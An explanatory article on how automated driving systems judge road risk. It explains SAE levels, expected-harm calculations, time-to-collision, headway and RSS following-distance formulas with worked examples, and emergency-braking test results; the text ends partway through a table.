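# Can AI driving systems assess driving risk robustly?

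## What does it mean for a driving system to assess risk?

Risk assessment in automated driving means judging which things around a vehicle could cause harm, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and what the vehicle should do about it. Human drivers do this constantly and mostly without noticing, for instance when they slow down beside a row of parked cars. A self-driving vehicle needs software to do it, and the company behind the vehicle needs a way to show that the software does it well enough.

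The software has more responsibility when no human is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering body whose terms the US Department of Transportation has adopted, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software steers or brakes while a person remains responsible for watching the road. SAE calls these systems "driver support" (CleanTechnica, *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels*, 2021), though they are more commonly called driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, defined as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (definition reproduced in ANSI, 2018). At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system alerts them, but need not watch the road until then.

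A driving system is far easier to engineer when a human driver is watching. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, uses lane keeping as an example. No driver can correct a violent steering error, so engineers limit the steering force, which doesn't require sophisticated perception. They can leave a gentle drift out of the lane for the driver to correct, so one such failure in a thousand hours may be acceptable. When nobody is watching, every component that detects danger or reacts to it has to be good enough without a driver to correct its errors.

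Developers can make the task somewhat easier by restricting where and when the system drives. These restrictions are its operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. BMW's system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues use as their running example, it works at night and in tunnels but hands back to the driver in rain and before construction sites. If the driver fails to respond, it stops in its lane. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft required manufacturers to describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic that their systems can handle. Narrowing the conditions is usually the most effective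 way to cut risk because it removes hazards the software would otherwise have to handle, such as balls rolling across the road, which are rare on motorways. Robotaxis on city streets lack most of that protection.

### From a rolling ball to the brakes

When Nvidia launched its Alpamayo driving models, it gave the example of a ball rolling out from between two parked cars on a residential street. In this example, the car should slow down because it infers that a child may follow (The Week, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars*, 2026).

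A driving system first senses its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's robotaxis combine three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, cameras pick up colours and signs, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. Software merges these signals into a picture of the scene, which might show a small round object moving left, two stationary cars and an empty pavement. The picture would not include a child hidden behind the cars.

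Prediction is the part of the system that estimates where other road users will go next. The ball itself is easy, and hitting it would do little damage. What matters is a person whom no sensor has detected. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, call a visible clue of this kind a precursor, and they collected 523 driving scenarios in which one appears before the hazard does. The median time from the precursor to the collision or near-collision was about 2.9 seconds. From the moment the hazard itself came into view it was 1.5 seconds. At a steady 50 km/h that is the difference between 40 metres and 21. A hard stop from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 14 metres, plus 7 for every half-second of delay, so a car that waits to see the child has almost nothing to spare. (The team picked clips that contained a usable clue, so the figures describe those cases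 and not traffic in general.)

The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed. It might hold its speed, slow down, brake hard or steer around a hazard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the path the main model proposes before the car follows it. The whole cycle repeats many times a second. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead combining the stages in end-to-end models, single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). These models do the same job, but it is harder to see where in the network it happens.

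CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a real case close to the ball example. In a video that Waymo posted, two small dogs chase a ball into the road from behind parked vehicles, and children run after the dogs. The car brakes sharply when the first dog appears. That is good driving, but it doesn't show whether the ball affected the car's assessment of risk, because a dog in the road is reason enough to brake.

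### Hazard, severity and risk

A hazard is anything in or near the road that could lead to harm, including something nobody can see yet. This definition covers both the vehicle faults and behaviours that safety engineers often call hazards, such as failing brakes, and what drivers call hazards, such as a ball in the road or an icy bend. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, trace how a hazard leads to an injury. Hitting a pedestrian is always possible in public traffic, but this hazard stays latent until the vehicle does something dangerous near a pedestrian, such as failing to slow. If nobody controls that event, the pedestrian gets hurt.

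Severity is how much harm a collision or other bad outcome would do. Risk puts severity together with probability. It is the expected harm:

risk = (probability of outcome 1 × its severity) + (probability of outcome 2 × its severity) + …

with one term for each bad outcome that could follow. Some invented numbers show how it works. Put severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and give the car with the ball in front of it three options and two things that could go wrong.

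| Option | Hits a child | Struck from behind | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 2% × 80 = 1.6 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Ease off | 0.5% × 20 = 0.1 | 1% × 3 = 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Brake hard | 0.1% × 10 = 0.01 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 0.51 |

Easing off has the lowest score, so it is the best choice. If the street runs past a school, making the child ten times as likely, and nothing else changes, then holding speed scores 16, easing off 1.03 and braking hard 0.60. The car should now brake hard, even though the sensor data might be exactly the same in both cases.

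A real vehicle faces a continuous range of outcomes. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, therefore replace the sum with an integral over every position, heading and speed that the other road user might have, weighting the severity of each possible collision by its probability. Their severity measure depends on the speeds involved and on which part of one vehicle strikes which part of the other. If every collision were treated as equally severe, estimating risk would require only the probability of a collision. Because the car's estimate of the other road user's position is never exact, a close pass carries some risk even if the best estimate predicts a miss, and a planner that minimises risk will leave more room when the estimate is less certain.

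### The car's estimate and the developer's analysis

All of that concerns an estimate the system makes about one street, in a fraction of a second, while driving. Developers also analyze risk before release, and people easily confuse the two. The pre-release analysis covers whole classes of situations and does not directly control the brakes.

Under ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, developers grade each dangerous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm). The grades determine how rigorous the engineering must be. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) objects that the standard never states what level of risk is acceptable or how much each measure reduces it. Leaving these out worked for driver assistance, where the human driver was the benchmark.

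In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues calculate the risk from short-lived situations by multiplying four quantities: how often the situation occurs, the probability that the system then behaves dangerously, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. The product is a rate of injuries per hour, so a developer can start from an acceptable rate and calculate how often the system may behave dangerously. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a child runs out once in 1,000 hours of driving, that half of all failures to brake end in a collision, and that one in ten of those collisions causes a severe injury. If the developer will accept one severe injury per 100 million hours from this situation, the system may fail to brake at most once in every 5,000 times a child runs out. The overall limit is based on human drivers, who cause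 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours in the paper's illustration. The automated system has to do better than that by some margin.

The analysis determines how reliable the car must be, but it does not imply that the car computes any risk while driving. A developer could do the analysis very carefully and still release a vehicle whose planner only keeps fixed distances.

### Recognising, estimating, weighing

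Assessing risk on the road has three steps, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. First, it has to recognise the hazard, for example by noticing a ball and recognising that it makes a hidden child more likely. Second, it has to estimate how likely and how severe the possible outcomes are. Engineers often replace this estimate with a quicker measure, such as time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) or the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the company Mobileye proposed. Third, it has to weigh the risk against other hazards and the vehicle's other purposes.

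Outsiders often cannot tell which step went wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, where cars were double-parked. The US road safety regulator is asking whether the car took enough care given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, according to heise online's *Waymo robotaxi hits schoolchild near elementary school*. That question is about the car's speed before the child came into view. If the car was going too fast, it may have missed the signs of a school run, underestimated the risk they indicated, or given that risk too little weight against the goal of keeping moving.

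A driving system's aims are awkward to weigh against each other because they don't share a scale. The table above lists only harms, but a planner also has to make progress, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable, and Waymo grades its own driving on all of these. Nolte and colleagues point out that very cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility, so developers have to balance the two, and some risk always remains. Caution can also create hazards. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, many Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and a blocked street can hold up an ambulance.

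People sometimes help a driverless vehicle assess risk. In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path while it keeps driving. In remote driving, a person somewhere else takes over the whole task. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company told a US senator in a letter that the assistants advise the vehicles but do not steer them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its staff take direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman doubts that the two roles are so separate, because a vehicle can be "in charge" of the driving while a human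 performs part of it.

Remote staff can't help with the ball, because the car has only a second or two to react. They can help with slower decisions, such as whether to pass an emergency vehicle. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that Waymo's cars usually resolve the question before the assistant answers. But all seven companies that the senator asked refused to reveal how often their vehicles request help. So when a robotaxi handles an odd situation well, an observer can't be sure how much of the judgement was the software's.

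### Robustness

A risk assessment is robust if it stays accurate when conditions are rare or new. Machine-learning engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean that a small change in the input should not produce a large change in the output (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*). Driving needs that too, but it also needs sound judgement in situations that no developer foresaw. A large fleet can meet rare situations often. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week in early 2026, so its fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles about four times a week.

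Good average performance is weak evidence of robustness, because common cases dominate the average. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, openly available vision-language models (networks that take in images and answer in text) on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. The models judged correctly whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the photographs, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89.0%. The model with the best score for severity, 61.2%, identified none of the 58 scenes that the annotators had marked as high severity. These were general-purpose models looking at single still images, and undergraduates supplied the labels, so the results are little evidence about how robotaxis perform. But on a test with this mix of scenes, any system could misjudge every high-severity scene and still score 88%, because those scenes make up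 under 12% of the set.

More ordinary testing closes the gap slowly. Werling and colleagues imagine three sensors that each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them, respectively. Even for the sensor that missed none, the data can't establish a failure rate below about one in a thousand. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, the estimated chance of a missed pedestrian falls to about one in 90,000, but this assumes that the sensors fail independently. Dense fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and 1,000 encounters in mostly clear weather may include hardly any fog.

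## How do the common simple risk estimates work, and what do they leave out?

Most of the quick measures used in place of a full risk estimate predate self-driving cars. In 1968, General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts as a supplement to crash records. During the 1970s, researchers developed formulas for how close two road users had come to colliding. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) review more than 35 such measures in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, and warn that the early ones came from research on human drivers and that developers should take great care when adapting them to automated vehicles.

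Four common simple risk estimates are measured in seconds. They are time to collision, time headway, post-encroachment time and time to react. A fifth, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives a minimum distance.

Engineers like these measures because they need little data or computation. A car can calculate time to collision by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the difference in their speeds. It can repeat this many times a second, without any training data, and a driver or a judge can follow the reasoning. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (Puphal, Probst and Eggert, 2023) attributes two uses in production cars to this simplicity: adaptive cruise control regulates headway, and collision mitigation systems often rely on time to collision.

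### Time to collision

Time to collision is how long two vehicles have before they touch if both keep their current speed and course. It is the gap between them divided by their closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at traffic lights, traces the measure to work by Hayward in 1972.

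The estimate assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and stay on the same line. When the gap isn't closing, the division gives no meaningful result. Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, call the result undefined, while Westhofen and colleagues set it to infinity. Either way, a system that relies on this number alone has no basis for acting.

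Suppose two cars travel along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one 10 metres behind the other. Because their speeds are equal, their time to collision is infinite. Now the leader brakes at 8 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road, and the follower brakes just as hard one second later. In that second the leader loses 8 m/s and the gap shrinks from 10 metres to 6. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 8 m/s and covers the 6-metre gap in three-quarters of a second. It hits the leader at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h), while still travelling at 24 m/s.

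Once the leader starts braking, the time to collision falls from infinity to about 2.3 seconds after half a second, and to 0.75 seconds after a full second. But a follower with equally good brakes has to start braking within a third of a second to avoid a crash, and at that point the time to collision is still 3.6 seconds. A system that waited for it to drop below 1.5 seconds would start braking 0.68 seconds after the leader and crash, even if its brakes worked instantly.

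Some variants also use acceleration. In this example, such a variant would drop from infinity to 1.6 seconds as soon as the car measured the leader's braking, which is an improvement. But it would still be infinite just before the braking, when the follower had the chance to increase the gap.

### Headway, post-encroachment time and time to react

Time headway catches what time to collision misses here. It is the time the follower needs to reach the spot where the leader is now:

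time headway = gap ÷ follower's speed

The headway between the two motorway cars is 10 ÷ 30, or a third of a second. That is also the longest the follower can take to react without crashing, because when two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the follower avoids a crash only if it reacts within its headway. A driver who keeps to the two-second rule therefore has two seconds to react. Regulators in several countries use headway in their recommendations and as a threshold for fines, according to Westhofen and colleagues.

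Headway doesn't account for the speed of the vehicle in front. A car doing 20 m/s has a headway of 2 seconds whether it is 40 metres behind another car doing 20 m/s or 40 metres from the back of a stationary queue. In the first case the driver doesn't need to react, but in the second the driver must immediately brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision. Headway and time to collision compensate fairly well for each other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to compute both.

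Neither was made for crossing paths. Post-encroachment time was, and it concerns the patch of road that two road users both pass through:

post-encroachment time = moment the second one enters the patch − moment the first one leaves it

If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path at 3.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 3.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. This value is known only after the encounter is over, as Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, so it can't trigger the brakes. It is used to study recorded traffic, but even there it can mislead, because it measures the outcome after everyone has reacted. A driver who makes a panic stop and lets the pedestrian walk clear may produce a long value that makes the encounter look safe. Predictive versions exist, but they use forecast times instead of observed ones, so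 they depend on the forecast.

Time to react, a more practical measure, is how long the car can wait before it must act to avoid a collision. For each manoeuvre the car might make (braking, steering or accelerating hard), engineers calculate the latest moment at which that manoeuvre would still avoid the collision. Time to react is the largest of these values, since only one manoeuvre has to work.

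A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, so the car has 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before it must start braking. If it can instead move 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s², which takes about 0.9 seconds, it can wait 2.1 seconds. Its time to react is the longer of these two waits, 2.1 seconds. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the time left before braking falls to half a second, although the time to collision is still 3 seconds. Time to react is more useful because it accounts for grip, but this means that someone has to supply a figure for the grip of the tyres. The calculation also considers only one obstacle at a time, so a separate check must establish that the next lane is empty.

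### The RSS following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. They argue that a car can guarantee only that it won't cause a crash, not that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it.

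Their best-known formula covers following another car. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The follower takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating until it does. Then it brakes at some rate it can be sure of achieving. The minimum gap is the follower's total stopping distance minus the leader's:

minimum gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here, v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed, t is the response time, a is the follower's acceleration during that time, b is the follower's guaranteed braking, and c is the leader's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

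For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 43 metres. Assuming that the follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead reduces the minimum gap to about 24 metres for the same traffic.

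| Assumptions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 43 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s², response time 1 s | 63 m |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s², leader at 10 m/s² | 48 m |

So the result depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about brakes, and 43 metres is much less exact than it looks. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study that Intel funded, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the minimum gap for every combination of good and bad braking, with both cars at 25 m/s. The gap ranged from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent grip behind a leader with very little, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface.

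Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a follower cannot know how good the leader's brakes are. If it assumes they are infinitely good, it has to treat every car ahead as if it had already stopped, and traffic stops flowing. If it underestimates them, the leader may brake harder than expected and the guarantee fails. They want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what behaviour road users may reasonably expect from each other.

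RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The car must then make a "proper response". For a follower, this means braking at the guaranteed rate or harder, once the response time is up, until the gap is safe again. RSS formalises five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the two motorway cars 10 metres apart, the formula gives a minimum gap of 42 metres (with the follower braking at 6 m/s² and the other assumptions as before), so RSS marks the situation as dangerous even though the time to collision is infinite.

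### Where each measure is valid

Time to collision works well when one car follows another. It often fails at junctions because, as Westhofen and colleagues explain, the simplest versions treat each vehicle as a point, and two points on crossing paths almost never reach the same place at exactly the same instant.

Suppose one car is 30 metres from a crossing and doing 15 m/s, while another approaches at right angles, 22 metres away and doing 10 m/s. They reach the crossing after 2.0 and 2.2 seconds. If the cars are treated as points, they never meet, so the time to collision is infinite. But their centres pass within 1.7 metres of each other, and cars are nearly 2 metres wide and more than 4 long, so they crash.

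Engineers can improve the estimate by giving the vehicles their real shapes, or by computing when the two will be closest and how close they will be. Eggert and Puphal (2023) take the second approach in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*. It can also grade near misses, which they explain plain time to collision can't do because it presumes that a collision will happen. They say other two-dimensional versions generally lack support in theory or data. Salah and colleagues, whose review of 56 sources concentrates on junctions and city roads, find that no single measure is valid everywhere. They accept two-dimensional time to collision for crossing paths, but recommend the one-dimensional version when one vehicle follows another. For crossings and for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, they recommend post-encroachment time, provided that an answer after the event is soon enough.

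Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues (2021) say in *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* that time to collision, headway and time to react work only for rear-end collisions in one dimension. That seems right for headway, but for time to react it depends on the implementation, because Westhofen and colleagues' definition accepts any predicted path, curved or straight. Much of a measure's validity depends on the motion model behind it, so a better forecast of where the other car is going improves the estimate without any change to the formula.

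None of these reviews ranks the measures by error rate. Westhofen and colleagues say that accuracy depends too much on the details of each implementation to state in general, and they rely on expert judgement to match measures to uses. They advise combining several measures, especially in cities. One combination they describe counts the braking or steering needed to avoid a crash only when the two vehicles are also due to reach the same point at nearly the same time, so that a distant crossing car doesn't set off an alarm.

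### What the formulas drop

The most obvious omission is a driver's change of intention. When a car in the next lane begins to indicate, its time to collision stays infinite until it moves across, though a human driver would already be easing off the accelerator. RSS instead assumes that other drivers may do anything up to a fixed limit, so it treats a calm driver and an erratic one alike.

Simple risk estimates also leave out measurement uncertainty. Suppose a sensor puts the closing speed at 1 m/s, give or take 0.5, with 20 metres to go. The estimated time to collision is 20 seconds, but the true value could be anywhere from 13 to 40. A planner that receives only the estimate can't distinguish a precise measurement from an imprecise one. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues note that such measures typically treat the motion of both vehicles as fixed and known. Probabilistic models are designed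 largely to account for this missing uncertainty.

Most of the measures also omit severity, so they cover only half of risk as section 1 defined it. A planner that ranks hazards by time to collision would give the same rank to a car 10 metres from the one ahead and closing at 5 m/s as to a car 60 metres away and closing at 30 m/s, because both have a time to collision of 2 seconds. An old statistical rule that Westhofen and colleagues reproduce estimates the chance that a two-car crash is fatal as (Δv ÷ 31.74)⁴, where Δv is the sudden change in a car's speed in metres per second. If the cars weigh the same and nobody brakes, each changes speed by half the closing speed. The rule then gives a chance of about 1 in 26,000 for the slow crash and 1 in 20 for the fast one.

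Hidden road users are a harder problem, because the formulas compare pairs of known objects, and a child behind a parked car has no measured position or speed. RSS has a rule about limited visibility, but it doesn't specify how careful to be. Koopman and colleagues point out that there would be gridlock all day if cars assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out. They suggest letting context change the assumptions. Late at night the car would assume that a child is unlikely, and when a ball rolls into the street it would assume that a child is coming and slow right down. This is sensible, but the car would need something other than the formula to recognise what the ball means, which is the hard part.

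The road surface strongly affects driving risk, but time to collision, headway and post-encroachment time leave it out. Time to react and RSS include it only indirectly, through the braking rate. According to Koopman and colleagues, that rate can be wrong because of wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up some of the grip. Using average road conditions isn't enough either, because in snow the car in front may stop in a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

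Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller also object, in *Realistic Single-Shot and Long-Term Collision Risk for a Human-Style Safer Driving*, that time to collision ignores the map, traffic law and the way drivers respond to one another. A car approaching from a side road has the same time to collision whether it has a stop sign or priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added right of way to their own model because, without it, a car on the main road would have to slow for anyone driving up to the junction. They also added a duty to prevent a crash when someone else ignores right of way. The car must therefore know who has priority, which it can only learn from a map or by reading the signs correctly.

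### False alarms and late braking

Before a risk measure in seconds can trigger braking, someone has to choose the value at which the car brakes. Any value will cause some unnecessary braking or some late braking.

In the motorway example, the follower would have needed a trigger of at least 3.6 seconds to avoid the crash. For a car approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h, the same trigger would fire 50 metres from the queue. A driver can stop comfortably in that distance, braking at about 2 m/s², so the system would keep interrupting good driving. A 1.5-second trigger would not interrupt that driver, but it would brake too late on the motorway. No single value suits both situations, because the danger depends on things that the number doesn't include.

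Engineers describe the trade-off using sensitivity, the share of dangerous situations that the trigger catches, and specificity, the share of harmless ones that it ignores. Because danger is rare, most of a trigger's alarms can be false even when both rates are high. In an invented example, one close approach in 10,000 is dangerous, and a trigger has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million approaches, it would brake for 99 real dangers and 9,999 harmless situations. Specificity would have to reach 99.99% to reduce this to about one false alarm for every real one. Each needless hard stop also risks a collision from behind.

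*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on which limit, between about 1 and 2.5 seconds, marks an encounter as dangerous, and notes that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It considers such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating the size of the risk. (Section 7 covers how well near misses predict crashes.) Westhofen and colleagues observe that the limit for an automated vehicle can differ from the limit for a human driver.

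A better measure can ease the trade-off. Puphal and colleagues report that time to collision detected only crashes between vehicles on the same line, a little over 0.7 seconds ahead, while their own probabilistic model detected crashes at junctions too, at least 1.1 seconds ahead and with few false alarms. The comparison comes from the model's inventors, and even their model needed someone to set a threshold. They say a lower one would have made it more sensitive. Nahata and colleagues also had to choose a threshold. They criticise older measures for giving only yes-or-no answers, and they trained models to give graded scores as well. But for their own yes-or-no version, they labelled any road user who would end up within 10 metres of the car as high risk, which in a city includes almost everyone on the pavement.

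Choosing the parameters for RSS involves the same trade-off. Assuming weak brakes for the follower and strong ones for the leader catches more dangers, but it also requires a gap so long that other drivers will keep pulling into it. These assumptions therefore reduce what Koopman and colleagues call permissiveness, which is how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety rules.

### The case for a rule simple enough to prove

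The best argument for simple rules is that people can check them. With a six-input formula, an engineer can prove what the car will do in every case the assumptions cover, including cases that have never come up in a test drive.

The RSS proof for following another car starts from a moment when the gap is safe. No collision can happen until the gap becomes unsafe. At that instant, the follower still has the minimum distance, and the formula ensures that the prescribed braking will either restore a safe gap or stop the car without a collision. The argument then starts again from a safe gap, so it holds for a drive of any length. The proof also works for each pair of vehicles separately, so a car in heavy traffic can check its neighbours one by one and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation quick.

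*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the longitudinal (front-to-back) part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proves that no collision occurs in the model. The proof carries over to program code generated from the model, so errors in translating the mathematics into software are less of a concern.

Testing can't offer this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The arithmetic is sound, but Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument, and the target is a thousand times stricter than the human rate used in the calculation. Iberraken and Adouane (2023) say in *Safety of autonomous vehicles* that the opacity of end-to-end models makes their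 safety hard to guarantee, but that hand-built models also bring errors and simplifications.

A simple rule can also serve as a check on a more complex planner. RSS doesn't depend on how the rest of the system works, so the planner can propose a path and the rule can reject it. The rule's omissions matter less in this role, provided that it errs on the cautious side. But the rule and the planner use the same information about the road, so if the sensors miss a cyclist, neither will account for her.

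The guarantee also holds only under its assumptions, which are easy to violate. Koopman and colleagues found that the following-distance formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, it can hit the leader before either car stops, even when the formula predicts that it will stop behind the leader. For example, a follower doing 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² might be behind a leader doing 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². If the follower takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the original formula gives a minimum gap of 21 metres. The cars need 23.5 metres, so at 22 metres they would collide while both were still moving. The theorem isn't false, but it doesn't cover this case, because the original proof assumed that the follower's guaranteed braking was weaker than the leader's hardest braking. Someone who used the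 formula without reading the proof wouldn't know this.

Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula and proposed a way to keep the proofs without assuming icy roads everywhere. A developer would divide the operating conditions into many small regions, such as a flat, dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and prove the rule for the worst case in each. The car would then estimate which region it was in. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, for example, it would switch to the icy assumptions before it had detected any ice. The safety argument is exact within each region, but the choice of region is probabilistic, and they left the mathematics for making that choice to future work.

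## What is known about how deployed systems weigh hazards?

Simple risk estimates are easy to find in the research literature, but it is much harder to learn which of them cars use, because companies keep most of their driving software secret. Outsiders can test finished cars, read the planning code that a few developers have published, and read what companies write about their own systems. These sources cover different vehicles, so the premise that deployed systems use crude estimates could be true of some systems and false of others.

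### How emergency braking decides

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It is the most widespread system that assesses danger on the road on its own. By December 2026, all 20 carmakers that had signed a voluntary pledge were fitting it to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*. It counts as driver assistance, so it needs to catch only the emergencies that the driver misses.

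Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a simplified emergency braking system for research. It predicts where the car and the road users ahead of it will be over the next five seconds, based on their current speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If it keeps predicting for more than 0.3 seconds that their outlines will touch, it brakes moderately when the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and as hard as it can when it is below 0.6 seconds.

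Both limits come from PreSafe, a commercial system from 2009 that was among the first able to brake at full force. The second limit triggers full braking only 0.6 seconds before the predicted impact. A car doing 50 km/h covers 8 metres in that time but needs about 12 to stop, so the full-braking stage alone would only slow the car to about 28 km/h before it hit.

Betschinske and Peters ran their system on drone recordings of real traffic. It never braked in almost 36,000 km of motorway driving, but at junctions it braked at least 169 times in 602 km, or about once every 3.6 km. Drivers would not accept braking this frequent, so a commercial system needs more than a time limit.

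*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) studies cars that exchange radio messages, and lists the conditions for braking. The system must predict a crash, the time to collision must be below a limit, and the car must not be accelerating hard. Even then, the system waits until the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash, and emergency braking also waits until it is too late to steer around the obstacle. Waiting reduces false alarms, but the system does nothing about earlier signs of danger.

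Both of these triggers are researchers' reconstructions. Evidence about production cars comes from track tests. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. In daylight, the time to collision at which cars began to brake changed little with speed.

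A system that starts braking at a fixed time before impact would produce the nearly constant timing that Kidd and colleagues found. A system that waited for the last moment to brake would have to start earlier at higher speeds, about 0.7 seconds before impact at 40 km/h and 1.0 seconds at 60 km/h (assuming that it brakes at 8 m/s²). A fixed time of around one second would also fit their finding that the cars could on average stop for the dummy from speeds below 67 km/h, since a car that starts braking one second before impact at 9 m/s² can stop from 65 km/h at most.

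This is fairly good evidence that production systems have used time to collision or a measure that behaves like it. It isn't proof, because averages over 212 vehicles could hide several kinds of trigger, and manufacturers can tune their systems to a test they know in advance. The tests also encourage thinking in terms of time to collision. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), a protocol from the European car safety rating programme, defines the term.

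### Darkness, junctions and ice

Kidd and colleagues found that the maximum speed from which the cars could stop fell to 49 km/h at night with low beams, but was the same as in daylight with high beams. The trigger for braking presumably doesn't depend on the headlight setting, so the cars probably detected the dummy too late with low beams.

The American motoring association AAA found the same kind of problem in newer cars. In the tests reported in its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), drivers in four newer models approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h on an unlit track. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, whereas the 2019 versions of the same models had hit it every time.

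| Car | Avoided the dummy at night | Time to collision when braking began |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 1.15 to 1.38 s |
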